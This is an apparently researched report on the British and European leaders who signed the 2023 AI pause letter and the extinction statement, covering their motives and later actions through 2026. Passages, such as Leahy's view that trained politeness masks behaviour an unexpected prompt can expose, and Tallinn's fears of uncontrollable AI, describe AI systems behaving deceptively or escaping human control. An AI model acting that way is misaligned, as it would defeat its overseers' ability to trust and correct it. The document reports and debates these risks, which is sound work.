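# British and European leaders who signed the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement

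## What did the two texts say, and which British and European leaders signed them?

In the spring of 2023, two non-profits each published a short text about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and invited people to sign it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), an open letter dated 22 March. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco released its "Statement on AI Risk" (the extinction statement), a single sentence about human extinction. The heads of several British and European laboratories, companies and research institutes signed one or both.

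In mid-March OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, and Google and Microsoft were rushing their own AI products to market. But much of the argument that followed was about systems that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across the full range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly all of them. Extinction risk is the chance that a technology or event kills all of humanity. Definitions of AGI vary a little. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI reserves the term for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a higher bar than matching an ordinary person.

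### The pause letter

The main demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, so laboratories could go on selling and using the models they already had. Most AI research could also continue. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

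FLI proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to jointly write safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard of proof and a very demanding one for software that its own makers do not fully understand. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and the large pools of computing power behind them, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, audits and certification, and liability for harm. The letter also called for public funding for safety research and for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

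FLI said a pause was needed because laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It listed harms ranging from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Someone worried mainly about misinformation could sign it without taking a view on whether AI might kill everyone, and many did.

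The letter's weak point was its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody had defined. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complaining that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". FLI partly conceded the point. In its FAQs it suggested that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some limit, but it did not name the limit. It also accepted that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. FLI answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is limited because those scientists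 were halting their own work, whereas most signatories of the pause letter were asking somebody else to stop.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". It contains no deadline, threshold, or instruction to a laboratory or government.

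CAIS deliberately kept the extinction statement short. It said that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks when so many other risks are under discussion, and that a succinct statement might help them do so. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously, meaning that these experts would all know of each other's concern, and know that the others knew of it too. A longer text would have given potential signatories more to object to. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, reportedly proposed the one-sentence format, though the statement page and the press release list him only as a signatory. He had also signed the pause letter.

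The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later described the difference in similar terms in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, writing that its own text was meant to establish a consensus about risk, while FLI's called for a specific policy on a clear time frame. Fortune noted the irony that Altman, who had faulted the pause letter for lacking nuance, signed a text with even less detail. The difference in purpose largely explains his decision, since a person can reasonably demand precision from a proposal to halt his company's work and not from a statement of priorities.

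### How the organisers collected and checked names

FLI staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, who works at Berkeley, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories, by FLI's account, first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign, and they had no say in its wording.

Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI had meant to publish it, and pranksters added names through the open signing form. Altman and Bill Gates both appeared near the top. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* quotes Anthony Aguirre of FLI as saying that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then turned up again. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over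 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on reporting in The Guardian, also named the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he did not support the letter. By 31 March FLI was vouching for the signatories at the top of its list, but not for all of them.

An undated Future of Life Institute (FLI) note on its open letters describes a fuller procedure, in which every published signature goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a vetting team. FLI labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly said they signed. This procedure clearly did not fully work in the last week of March 2023.

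The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had two months to learn from this episode before launching its statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or through personal contact, and its signing form sends a verification email before a name can appear. No comparable reports of false names followed the launch. A name on the CAIS list is therefore stronger evidence that the person signed than a name on the pause letter.

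Sources give different totals for the pause letter. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* counted more than 1,800 two days later. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the figure at over 50,000 within two months, but FLI's own page shows 31,810. Neither source explains the gap. The larger number may count every submission and the smaller one only those that passed vetting, since Pirate Wires quotes a notice in which FLI paused the display of new names until its checkers cleared a backlog. This explanation is a guess, and 31,810 is the safer number to cite.

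### Who signed

The table of British and European leaders covers people who led a British or European body, whatever their nationality. It therefore includes Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, none of whom is British. It also includes Russell, Mustafa Suleyman and Geoffrey Hinton, who are British but worked in North America.

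| Name | Post as listed | Text signed |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Extinction statement |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist and co-founder, Google DeepMind | Extinction statement |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | Extinction statement |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI (California) | Extinction statement |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Both |
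| Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture | Both |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI (London) | Both |
| Ian Hogarth | Co-author, *State of AI Report* | Both |
| Martin Rees | Professor of physics, Cambridge | Extinction statement |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director, CSER (pause letter); director, AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge (extinction statement) | Both |
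| Huw Price | Emeritus professor of philosophy, Cambridge (pause letter) and Bonn (extinction statement) | Both |
| Kersti Kaljulaid | Former president of Estonia | Extinction statement |
| Carles Sierra | Director, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), Spain; president, European Association for AI | Pause letter |
| Mateo Valero | Director, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Pause letter |
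| Frank Hutter | Professor and head of the ELLIS machine-learning unit, Freiburg | Both |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor of computer science, Toronto | Extinction statement |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Both |

The entries for the extinction statement come from the Center for AI Safety's list as of October 2024. The center may have updated some job titles by then, but it still listed Suleyman and Mostaque in the jobs they had held in May 2023, so most entries probably date from the signing.

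The evidence for the pause letter is weaker. It rests mainly on *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy of FLI's list from March 2023 with 1,341 entries. A second early copy, in e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023), also lists Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sierra. Ó hÉigeartaigh's signature is certain because CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* links to a BBC interview in which he discussed why he had signed. The blogger's copy contains none of the four false names above, but it lists the chief executive of Getty Images twice and gives Elias Sundqvist the credentials of a retired American senator, word for word the same as those of Timothy Wirth some 300 places higher.

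Hogarth's signature on the pause letter is very probably real. He was an investor who in June 2023 became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, so it matters whether he had called for a pause a few months earlier. The copy lists him at number 650, far below the names FLI vouched for. But his description there matches the one he gave CAIS, and a prankster in March would more likely have picked somebody famous.

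People sometimes name Hinton as a signatory of the pause letter, but he is not in the early copy. They may be thinking of the extinction statement, which he did sign. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that he also signed a later FLI text, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The early copy does not show whether he, or any of the others with only "extinction statement" beside their names, signed the pause letter in April or later.

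Of the 17 people in the table, eight signed both texts, seven signed only the extinction statement and two signed only the pause letter. Three research staff at Google DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, signed both, while their superiors signed only the extinction statement, which contained no specific request to the company.

The table shows only some of the signatories. The CAIS list also includes Marc Warner, chief executive of the London AI company Faculty; Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of the German defence company Helsing; Peter Sarlin, who ran Silo AI in Finland; Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency; and Eva Vivalt, listed as director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Luc De Raedt, who directed the AI institute at KU Leuven in Belgium, signed the pause letter.

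### What early signatories thought they were signing

A signature is poor evidence of what the signatory believes. In the weeks after the pause letter appeared, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, tried to find out more. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, about one in four. Of these, 21 gave interviews and the rest wrote back or filled in a form. The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, so percentages drawn from it would mean little. The study is useful for its explanations from people who had thought about their signature, each of whom read and approved the account of their views.

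Almost none of these signatories seriously hoped for a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Moshe Vardi, an American computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

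Several respondents from Britain and Europe fit this description, though for quite different reasons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to draw attention to the risks. He thought that regulators might change something but that a thousand signatures would not. He complained of "bad engineering", in which companies release products they do not understand, something a railway would not be allowed to do. He also spoke of badly paid content moderators in Kenya and of AI's energy use, neither of which is the letter's main concern. Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory at Örebro in Sweden, was closer to FLI's position. He feared that people were building systems too complex to understand or control and would use them anyway, and he hoped to alert both politicians and the public. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School in Birmingham,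 had little faith in politicians and wrote that governments generally understand technology only as a source of tax revenue. He worried about disinformation so pervasive that nobody could trust anything not said face to face.

Alessandro Perilli, who ran the British research firm Unstable Reality, signed the pause letter but did not believe that any signatory expected a pause. He regarded the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators. He did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", but he wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise the data and methods behind its models. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems, so at least one signatory opposed its main demand, or at any rate the plain reading of it.

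These answers can't be assumed to apply to the leaders in the table, none of whom is among the interviewees Struckman and Kupiec quote. Tallinn had co-founded the organisation that wrote the pause letter and Russell had advised on the text, so they are very unlikely to have shared Vardi's reservations when they signed it. The extinction statement leaves less room for such private reservations because it is only one sentence long. Of Winfield, Saffiotti, Edwards and Perilli, only Saffiotti is also among the names CAIS displays.

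## Why did Google DeepMind's leaders sign the extinction statement while building advanced AI?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He was therefore responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT when he signed the extinction statement a few weeks later. Legg, the chief AGI scientist, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, signed too. Hassabis has explained his signature in some detail. For Legg and Ibrahim, there is better evidence of what they think of the risk than of why they signed.

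### Hassabis's reasons

In The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (July 2023), Nilay Patel put it to Hassabis that he had warned of extinction yet was pushing on in a competitive market. Hassabis agreed that there was "a creative tension" and said that Google wanted to be both bold and responsible. By bold he meant pursuing what AI could do for medicine and the climate. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he said a million researchers had used. Being responsible meant looking for problems in advance. He thought the makers of social media had failed to do this, and that everyone was discovering the unintended consequences 15 years later.

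Hassabis said he had signed to point out that people should consider extinction as systems came closer to AGI. He was hesitant about the odds, saying that he didn't think it was likely and then that he didn't know the time scale. He was sure that the danger did not come from the systems of 2023 or the next few years, but he wanted researchers to spend the following five or ten years developing rigorous tests of what AI systems can do, rather than begin "on the eve of them happening".

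Hassabis was blunter with his biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he thought "long and hard" about the extinction statement and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted "credible people to oppose the idea that there's no risk at all". He had Yann LeCun in mind, and said that nobody would have needed the statement if people like LeCun had not been denying the danger. He thought it worked, because when someone cited LeCun to dismiss the subject, others could now reply that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main laboratories disagreed.

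The two accounts are compatible, but later events influenced the second. Hassabis and LeCun quarrelled in public in the autumn of 2023, some months after the signing, and LeCun may be more prominent in Hassabis's memory for that reason. The biography also draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where Mallaby is a fellow. It is therefore good evidence of how Hassabis sees his motives, but weaker evidence of what they were.

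Hassabis's explanation for building a technology he fears has two parts. The first is that he expects AI to go well if its developers have time to do the work properly. He calls himself "a cautious optimist", and in October 2023 he told The Guardian that he did not belong to the pessimistic camp. The second is competition. He told Mallaby that there was some hope while the field had only a few leading actors who all knew each other. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules only work if most nations accept them. Stuart Russell went further in testimony quoted by PC Gamer, saying that the head of Google DeepMind had told him of "a race that they couldn't pull out of".

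This is a coherent position. If others will build AGI regardless, a careful laboratory does more good by helping to lead the work than by staying out of it. But every laboratory can reason this way, and each one that does gives the others another competitor to keep up with. The argument also depends on DeepMind being more careful than whoever would take its place, which outsiders can't easily check.

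### Why Hassabis did not sign the pause letter

Three DeepMind researchers signed the pause letter, but Hassabis refused. He told Mallaby that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". His first objection was that only the people who signed would stop, but a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China, and someone to monitor it.

His second objection was that a pause might make the AI race worse. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI research during which engineers kept improving chips and data centres. When it ended, a talented programmer working in a garage would have the computing power that only a data centre has now. The race would then be among many developers who didn't know each other, rather than a handful of laboratories that did.

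The first objection is strong, though FLI had not proposed a pause by signatories alone and wanted governments to step in if necessary. Hassabis could fairly reply that no government was about to do so. The second objection is much weaker against the pause letter than against the case he describes, because chips improve far less in six months than in ten years. It would be a good argument against a long ban on AI research that left hardware alone, but FLI had not requested one.

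Hassabis is the only one of the three leaders whose reasons for staying off the pause letter are well documented.

### Legg, Ibrahim and Suleyman

Legg was worried about extinction more than a decade before he signed the statement. In a 2011 interview on the web forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he guessed between 5% and 50% within about a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good model of this. He was not explaining his 2023 signature, but those views would have made him likely to sign.

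In April 2025 Legg and his colleagues at DeepMind published a paper on how to make AGI safe. They also treated AGI by 2030 as a real possibility. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, summarises the paper's four classes of risk: people misusing a system, a system working against its makers' intentions, accidents, and conflicting incentives among the people and organisations that use AI. Jack Clark, who co-founded DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, was struck that such a "typically quite understated" organisation would publish so short a timeline.

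The paper includes the permanent destruction of humanity among the severe harms that AGI might cause. But as Fortune (2025) pointed out, Legg and his co-authors did not say how this would happen. Most of their 145 pages are about how laboratories can reduce the threat. They left society to decide which less extreme harms count as severe. Legg said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that AI "can and should be regulated", at a time when governments were losing interest in regulation.

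Ibrahim joined DeepMind in 2018 as its first chief operating officer, after holding the same post at the online education company Coursera. She gave an interview by email within days of signing, which TNW published as *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), but it doesn't include her reason for signing. The risks she named were "bias, safety and inequality". She described sensible precautions that have little to do with extinction: an internal committee of researchers, ethicists and security staff that reviews projects, and consultations about AlphaFold with some thirty outside experts, who persuaded the company to publish even the model's low-confidence predictions.

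Ibrahim came closest to giving a reason three years later, by then chief AI readiness officer. In Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026), she said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". She recalled that investors in the early internet and social media had not discussed the dangers as they should have. She put the odds of extinction at "not zero" and said anything more exact would be a guess.

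Hassabis similarly told Mallaby that the risk was "nonzero". This is honest about the uncertainty, but it is a weak reason to sign the statement. The odds of an asteroid strike are also above zero, yet few people think it should rank with pandemics and nuclear war. To justify ranking AI risk with them, a signatory has to believe either that the probability is considerable or that the world can easily reduce it. Hassabis says he suspects the risk is significant, while Ibrahim declines to go beyond "not zero".

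Suleyman had left DeepMind before the extinction statement and signed it as head of Inflection AI. He too has continued to build advanced AI since signing. In 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and in November 2025 he announced a team there to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within limits that people set.

### Did they sign out of self-interest?

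One version of this charge is that the warning works as advertising, because a company that calls its product potentially world-ending is also saying how powerful the product is. The other is that frightened governments will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit like this.

Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) reported that LeCun accused some industry leaders of needlessly hyping doomsday scenarios and so helping those who wanted to ban open-source AI research. Anybody can download and modify open-source models, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was then their most prominent corporate backer, so it also had an interest. Hassabis rejected the criticism.

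Google had a possible motive for trying to shut out open-source competitors. A few weeks before the extinction statement, someone leaked a memo in which a Google engineer argued that the company had no lasting advantage over open-source models, which were catching up quickly. Hassabis told The Verge that the memo was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions. In the same interview, he worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful open models. But he said that open release was fine for now, because the systems were not yet powerful enough to be very dangerous, and he left any later restriction to governments and the wider public. If he had been trying to shut out open-source competitors, he would presumably have asked for more than this.

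The usual reply to both versions is that the concern is older than the products. Legg's 2011 interview is good evidence for this, and Hassabis publicly urged the industry to be cautious before the statement existed, in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. The same exchange recurred in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people took his post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, but that leading figures in AI had been expressing the same fear for years.

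The reply rebuts the claim that these people invented the danger to sell chatbots, but it is weaker as a general defence. DeepMind had no product in 2011, though it needed money, and some of its early backers, including Jaan Tallinn, cared a great deal about AI risk. Sincerity also doesn't prevent regulatory capture, because someone can truly fear extinction and still conclude, without conscious dishonesty, that the best safeguards are ones his own company could easily meet.

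In 2026, a former DeepMind communications employee recalled that the laboratory had once barred staff from talking publicly about extinction risk. If this one person's recollection is accurate, it counts against the advertising theory, since a company that thought such talk was good for business would hardly have forbidden it. But it also means that DeepMind as an institution was keeping quiet about a danger that at least one of its founders took very seriously, so the claim that its leaders had been warning everyone all along needs qualifying.

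### What they did in 2026

Hassabis's actions are a better test of him than his motives. In July 2026 he published a plan for an American body to test the most advanced AI models, and he described the plan in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most of the board's members would be independent. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

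Parts of Hassabis's proposal could be read as regulatory capture. The industry would pay for its own regulator, and Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other laboratory heads before he went public. The rules would cover open models as well as closed ones, and he even suggested that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" for a company. On the other hand, the rules would bind Google, whose models would be among the first tested, and would not apply to small companies whose models are well behind the leaders. Hassabis also stressed that the major laboratories' own future models were a source of danger, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted regulators to look elsewhere.

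Other critics thought the plan was too weak. The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argued that voluntary standards were inconsistent with Hassabis's own talk of extinction and of AGI within a few years, and that developers should halt work on superintelligence altogether. Critics also noted that the plan seemed to deal mainly with models intended for public release, whereas much of the danger may come from models that a laboratory uses only internally. This gap seems more serious, because a laboratory can use a model for months to help build the next one before anybody applies to release the first.

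Still, the plan is a real change from 2023. One of Hassabis's objections to the pause letter was that nobody could have monitored a pause, and he was now proposing an organisation that might be able to monitor one. Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns on extinction risk, said that month that DeepMind and Anthropic seemed more willing than OpenAI to discuss such proposals.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, after a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed Amodei before Hassabis did. According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Hassabis thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". The approach he backed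 differed from the 2023 pause letter's. When Amodei set out his ideas more fully in November, he opposed a general pause and proposed outside testing, a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

A company gives up little by endorsing a joint slowdown until it has to slow down. A slowdown may even suit the leading companies, since they would all save money and keep their places. The agreement looked less solid within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed how much harder it would be to put into practice, and its *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) followed later that day.

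The time that Hassabis had wanted to use for research was running out. In 2023 he had said that the field was nowhere near AGI. At Stanford in June 2026 he warned of a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and said that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford GSB, 2026). In July he thought it was "probably only a few short years away", and by October, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected it within two to three years. Legg's forecast was shorter still, though for a lower standard. In November, Digg reported, he gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, his term for a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. These dates are consistent with the five or ten years Hassabis spoke of in 2023, but most of the first five had passed, and he was still asking for a body to run the tests.

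Google's treatment of its own staff is less consistent with its leaders' warnings. In August 2026 it was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose its independence and its access to the research it was meant to monitor. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reported that DeepMind employees in London complained in November of legal restrictions on what they could tell the public about AI. Three months earlier, Ibrahim had said it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk. Some contracts restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google responded that it does not apply the restriction to former employees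 and has dropped it for new ones, but researchers who signed the older contracts want those changed too.

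## Why did technology founders and investors sign?

Jaan Tallinn, Connor Leahy, Emad Mostaque and Ian Hogarth signed both texts, and all four had a financial stake in AI. None of them ran a laboratory that could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, so a pause would have restricted them less than Demis Hassabis. But Tallinn and Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, which was trying to build such models, and Mostaque's company was releasing large models. Karim Beguir of the AI company InstaDeep, Marc Warner of Faculty and Torsten Reil of Helsing also signed the extinction statement.

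### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build the file-sharing service Kazaa and later Skype. His own organisation issued the pause letter, and he also had ties to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. A speaker profile from a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), lists him on the center's board in December 2023, although he may have joined after the statement came out.

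Tallinn became worried about AI in 2009 through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had met Yudkowsky to look for flaws in his arguments and had found none. He is convinced by the argument that humans rather than chimpanzees decide the future because humans are more capable, and that AI will probably not stop at the human level. He doesn't expect such an AI to be conscious, only very competent.

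Tallinn wanted to slow the largest training runs because he thought the danger began there. In the 1980s programmers wrote the rules of AI systems by hand, so they could read those rules. Developers of language models instead train them on enormous quantities of data and find out afterwards what they can do. Tallinn calls this "summon and tame", and he thinks it works only while the models are weak. He put the chance that a frontier training run would destroy the planet at between 1% and 50%.

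That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, and the top of it looks wrong. At a 50% risk per training run, the chance of surviving ten runs is about one in a thousand, and laboratories have since trained many more than ten models stronger than GPT-4. The 1% figure is harder to dismiss. At that risk, the world would survive fifty runs about 60% of the time, so its survival so far is only weak evidence against his lower figure.

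He also thought training was the stage governments could control. He compared it to enriching uranium, which takes so much energy and equipment that it is hard to hide. Controlling enrichment is much easier than stopping the finished material from spreading. Few organisations could afford the largest training runs, and governments could see the data centres. He hoped researchers would use a pause to study the inner workings of existing models and develop tests that a laboratory could run at intervals during training.

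Tallinn had spent more than a decade investing in the industry he now wanted to slow. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he had put over $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He backed DeepMind early, sat on its board, and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and to have some influence over companies that might do something dangerous. In April 2023 he said that "Plan A failed". He complained that people who were privately concerned avoided any public step to address the problem.

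He was disappointed that Anthropic didn't sign the pause letter. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. The policy didn't apply to its founders as individuals, and at least six of the seven are on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the extinction statement.

Tallinn's answer to the charge that he funded the race is frank, but it doesn't fully clear him, because an investor who leads a round does more than displace other people's money. He knew this at the time, and told Semafor that a safety-focused laboratory was a good thing but also "proliferation". Accounts differ on who made contact first. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (Forbes.kz, 2026) says that Amodei approached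 Tallinn in early 2021. If Semafor is right, Tallinn bears a little more of the responsibility.

The influence he gained by investing in Anthropic has also shrunk. In 2023 he was an observer on its board. Three years later, he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold that individual investors had less and less of a voice as the company grew, and that events moved too fast for someone who didn't live nearby. He had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its Mythos model, although he welcomed it as the first serious sign that a company might restrain itself.

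By December 2026 Tallinn wanted much more than a six-month pause. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless humans keep AI under control. He said AI was speeding up its own development and "that process needs to stop". Companies could keep using their current models during a moratorium.

According to Forbes.kz, his investment in Anthropic made him a billionaire. The halt to training he proposes would presumably lower the value of his shares, so it is hard to believe that he talks about extinction to make money. But a halt might cost Anthropic less than it first appears, since the company would keep its customers and could stop paying to train new models.

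### Connor Leahy

Leahy, a German-American researcher, co-founded Conjecture in 2022 to work on keeping AI under control. He too had helped to spread the technology, having co-founded EleutherAI in 2020, a group that set out to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and gave away what it built. Its GPT-J was the largest open GPT-3-style model when it came out in June 2021.

Leahy thought a pause was necessary because nobody knew how to control the systems that laboratories were about to build. Developers made chatbots polite by training them towards answers that people rated highly. Leahy told Time in February 2023 that this was like putting "a nice little mask on them with a smiley face". He thought that an unexpected prompt could still expose the behaviour underneath, and that more powerful models were no less alien. He feared that systems better than people at business, politics and manipulation would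 end up running the world. If he was right, good behaviour from today's chatbot is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, and a laboratory that trains the stronger one before knowing how to control it is gambling.

Leahy had a commercial interest in the pause, though probably a small one. Tallinn, who had invested in Conjecture, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company did not train the latest kind of model but tried to combine weaker ones into systems whose behaviour would be easier to predict. He also expected a pause to push companies to get more out of existing models, which would have suited Conjecture. None of this suggests that Leahy's fear was insincere, since he had presumably chosen the business because of it.

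Two of Leahy's colleagues, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti, also signed the extinction statement. Miotti later founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

Leahy's demands have changed along with his job. The pause letter had appealed mainly to laboratories, but by the autumn of 2023 he was urging governments to halt the development of AGI and accusing the big companies of trying to escape regulation. ControlAI now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence indefinitely. This avoids the question of what a six-month pause could achieve, but it makes the threshold harder to define. Regulators can measure the computing power used in a training run, whereas they might not recognise a superintelligence until somebody had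 built one.

### Emad Mostaque

Mostaque's signature is the hardest of the four to explain. His London company, Stability AI, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 for anyone to download and modify. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, was fascinated that the head of a company so close to the leading laboratories had signed. About three weeks after the pause letter appeared, Stability released a family of language models called StableLM.

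This did not break the terms of the letter, because the first StableLM models were far weaker than GPT-4. Mostaque could therefore support the pause and continue with his whole programme, while OpenAI would have had to stop. A pause would also have given Stability time to catch up, but there is no good evidence that he signed for this reason. Publishing the models still conflicted with the letter's purpose, because its drafters were worried about a race that nobody could control, and a developer cannot take back a model once it has been published for download.

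Mostaque voiced reservations almost immediately, writing on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the letter, but that it contained some interesting points. Many of the signatories interviewed by the MIT students also had reservations. His signature suggests that he wanted a debate about powerful AI, but it is poor evidence that he wanted laboratories to stop.

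Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024 and left the board. He said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI, because he thought a few companies were gaining too much control over the technology. He also had other reasons to leave, as Stability was short of money, investors had been pressing for his removal, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left. He then founded Intelligent Internet, which develops open AI systems. He seems to have still feared extinction after leaving Stability, since in late 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 50%, without specifying a period.

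### Ian Hogarth and the British government

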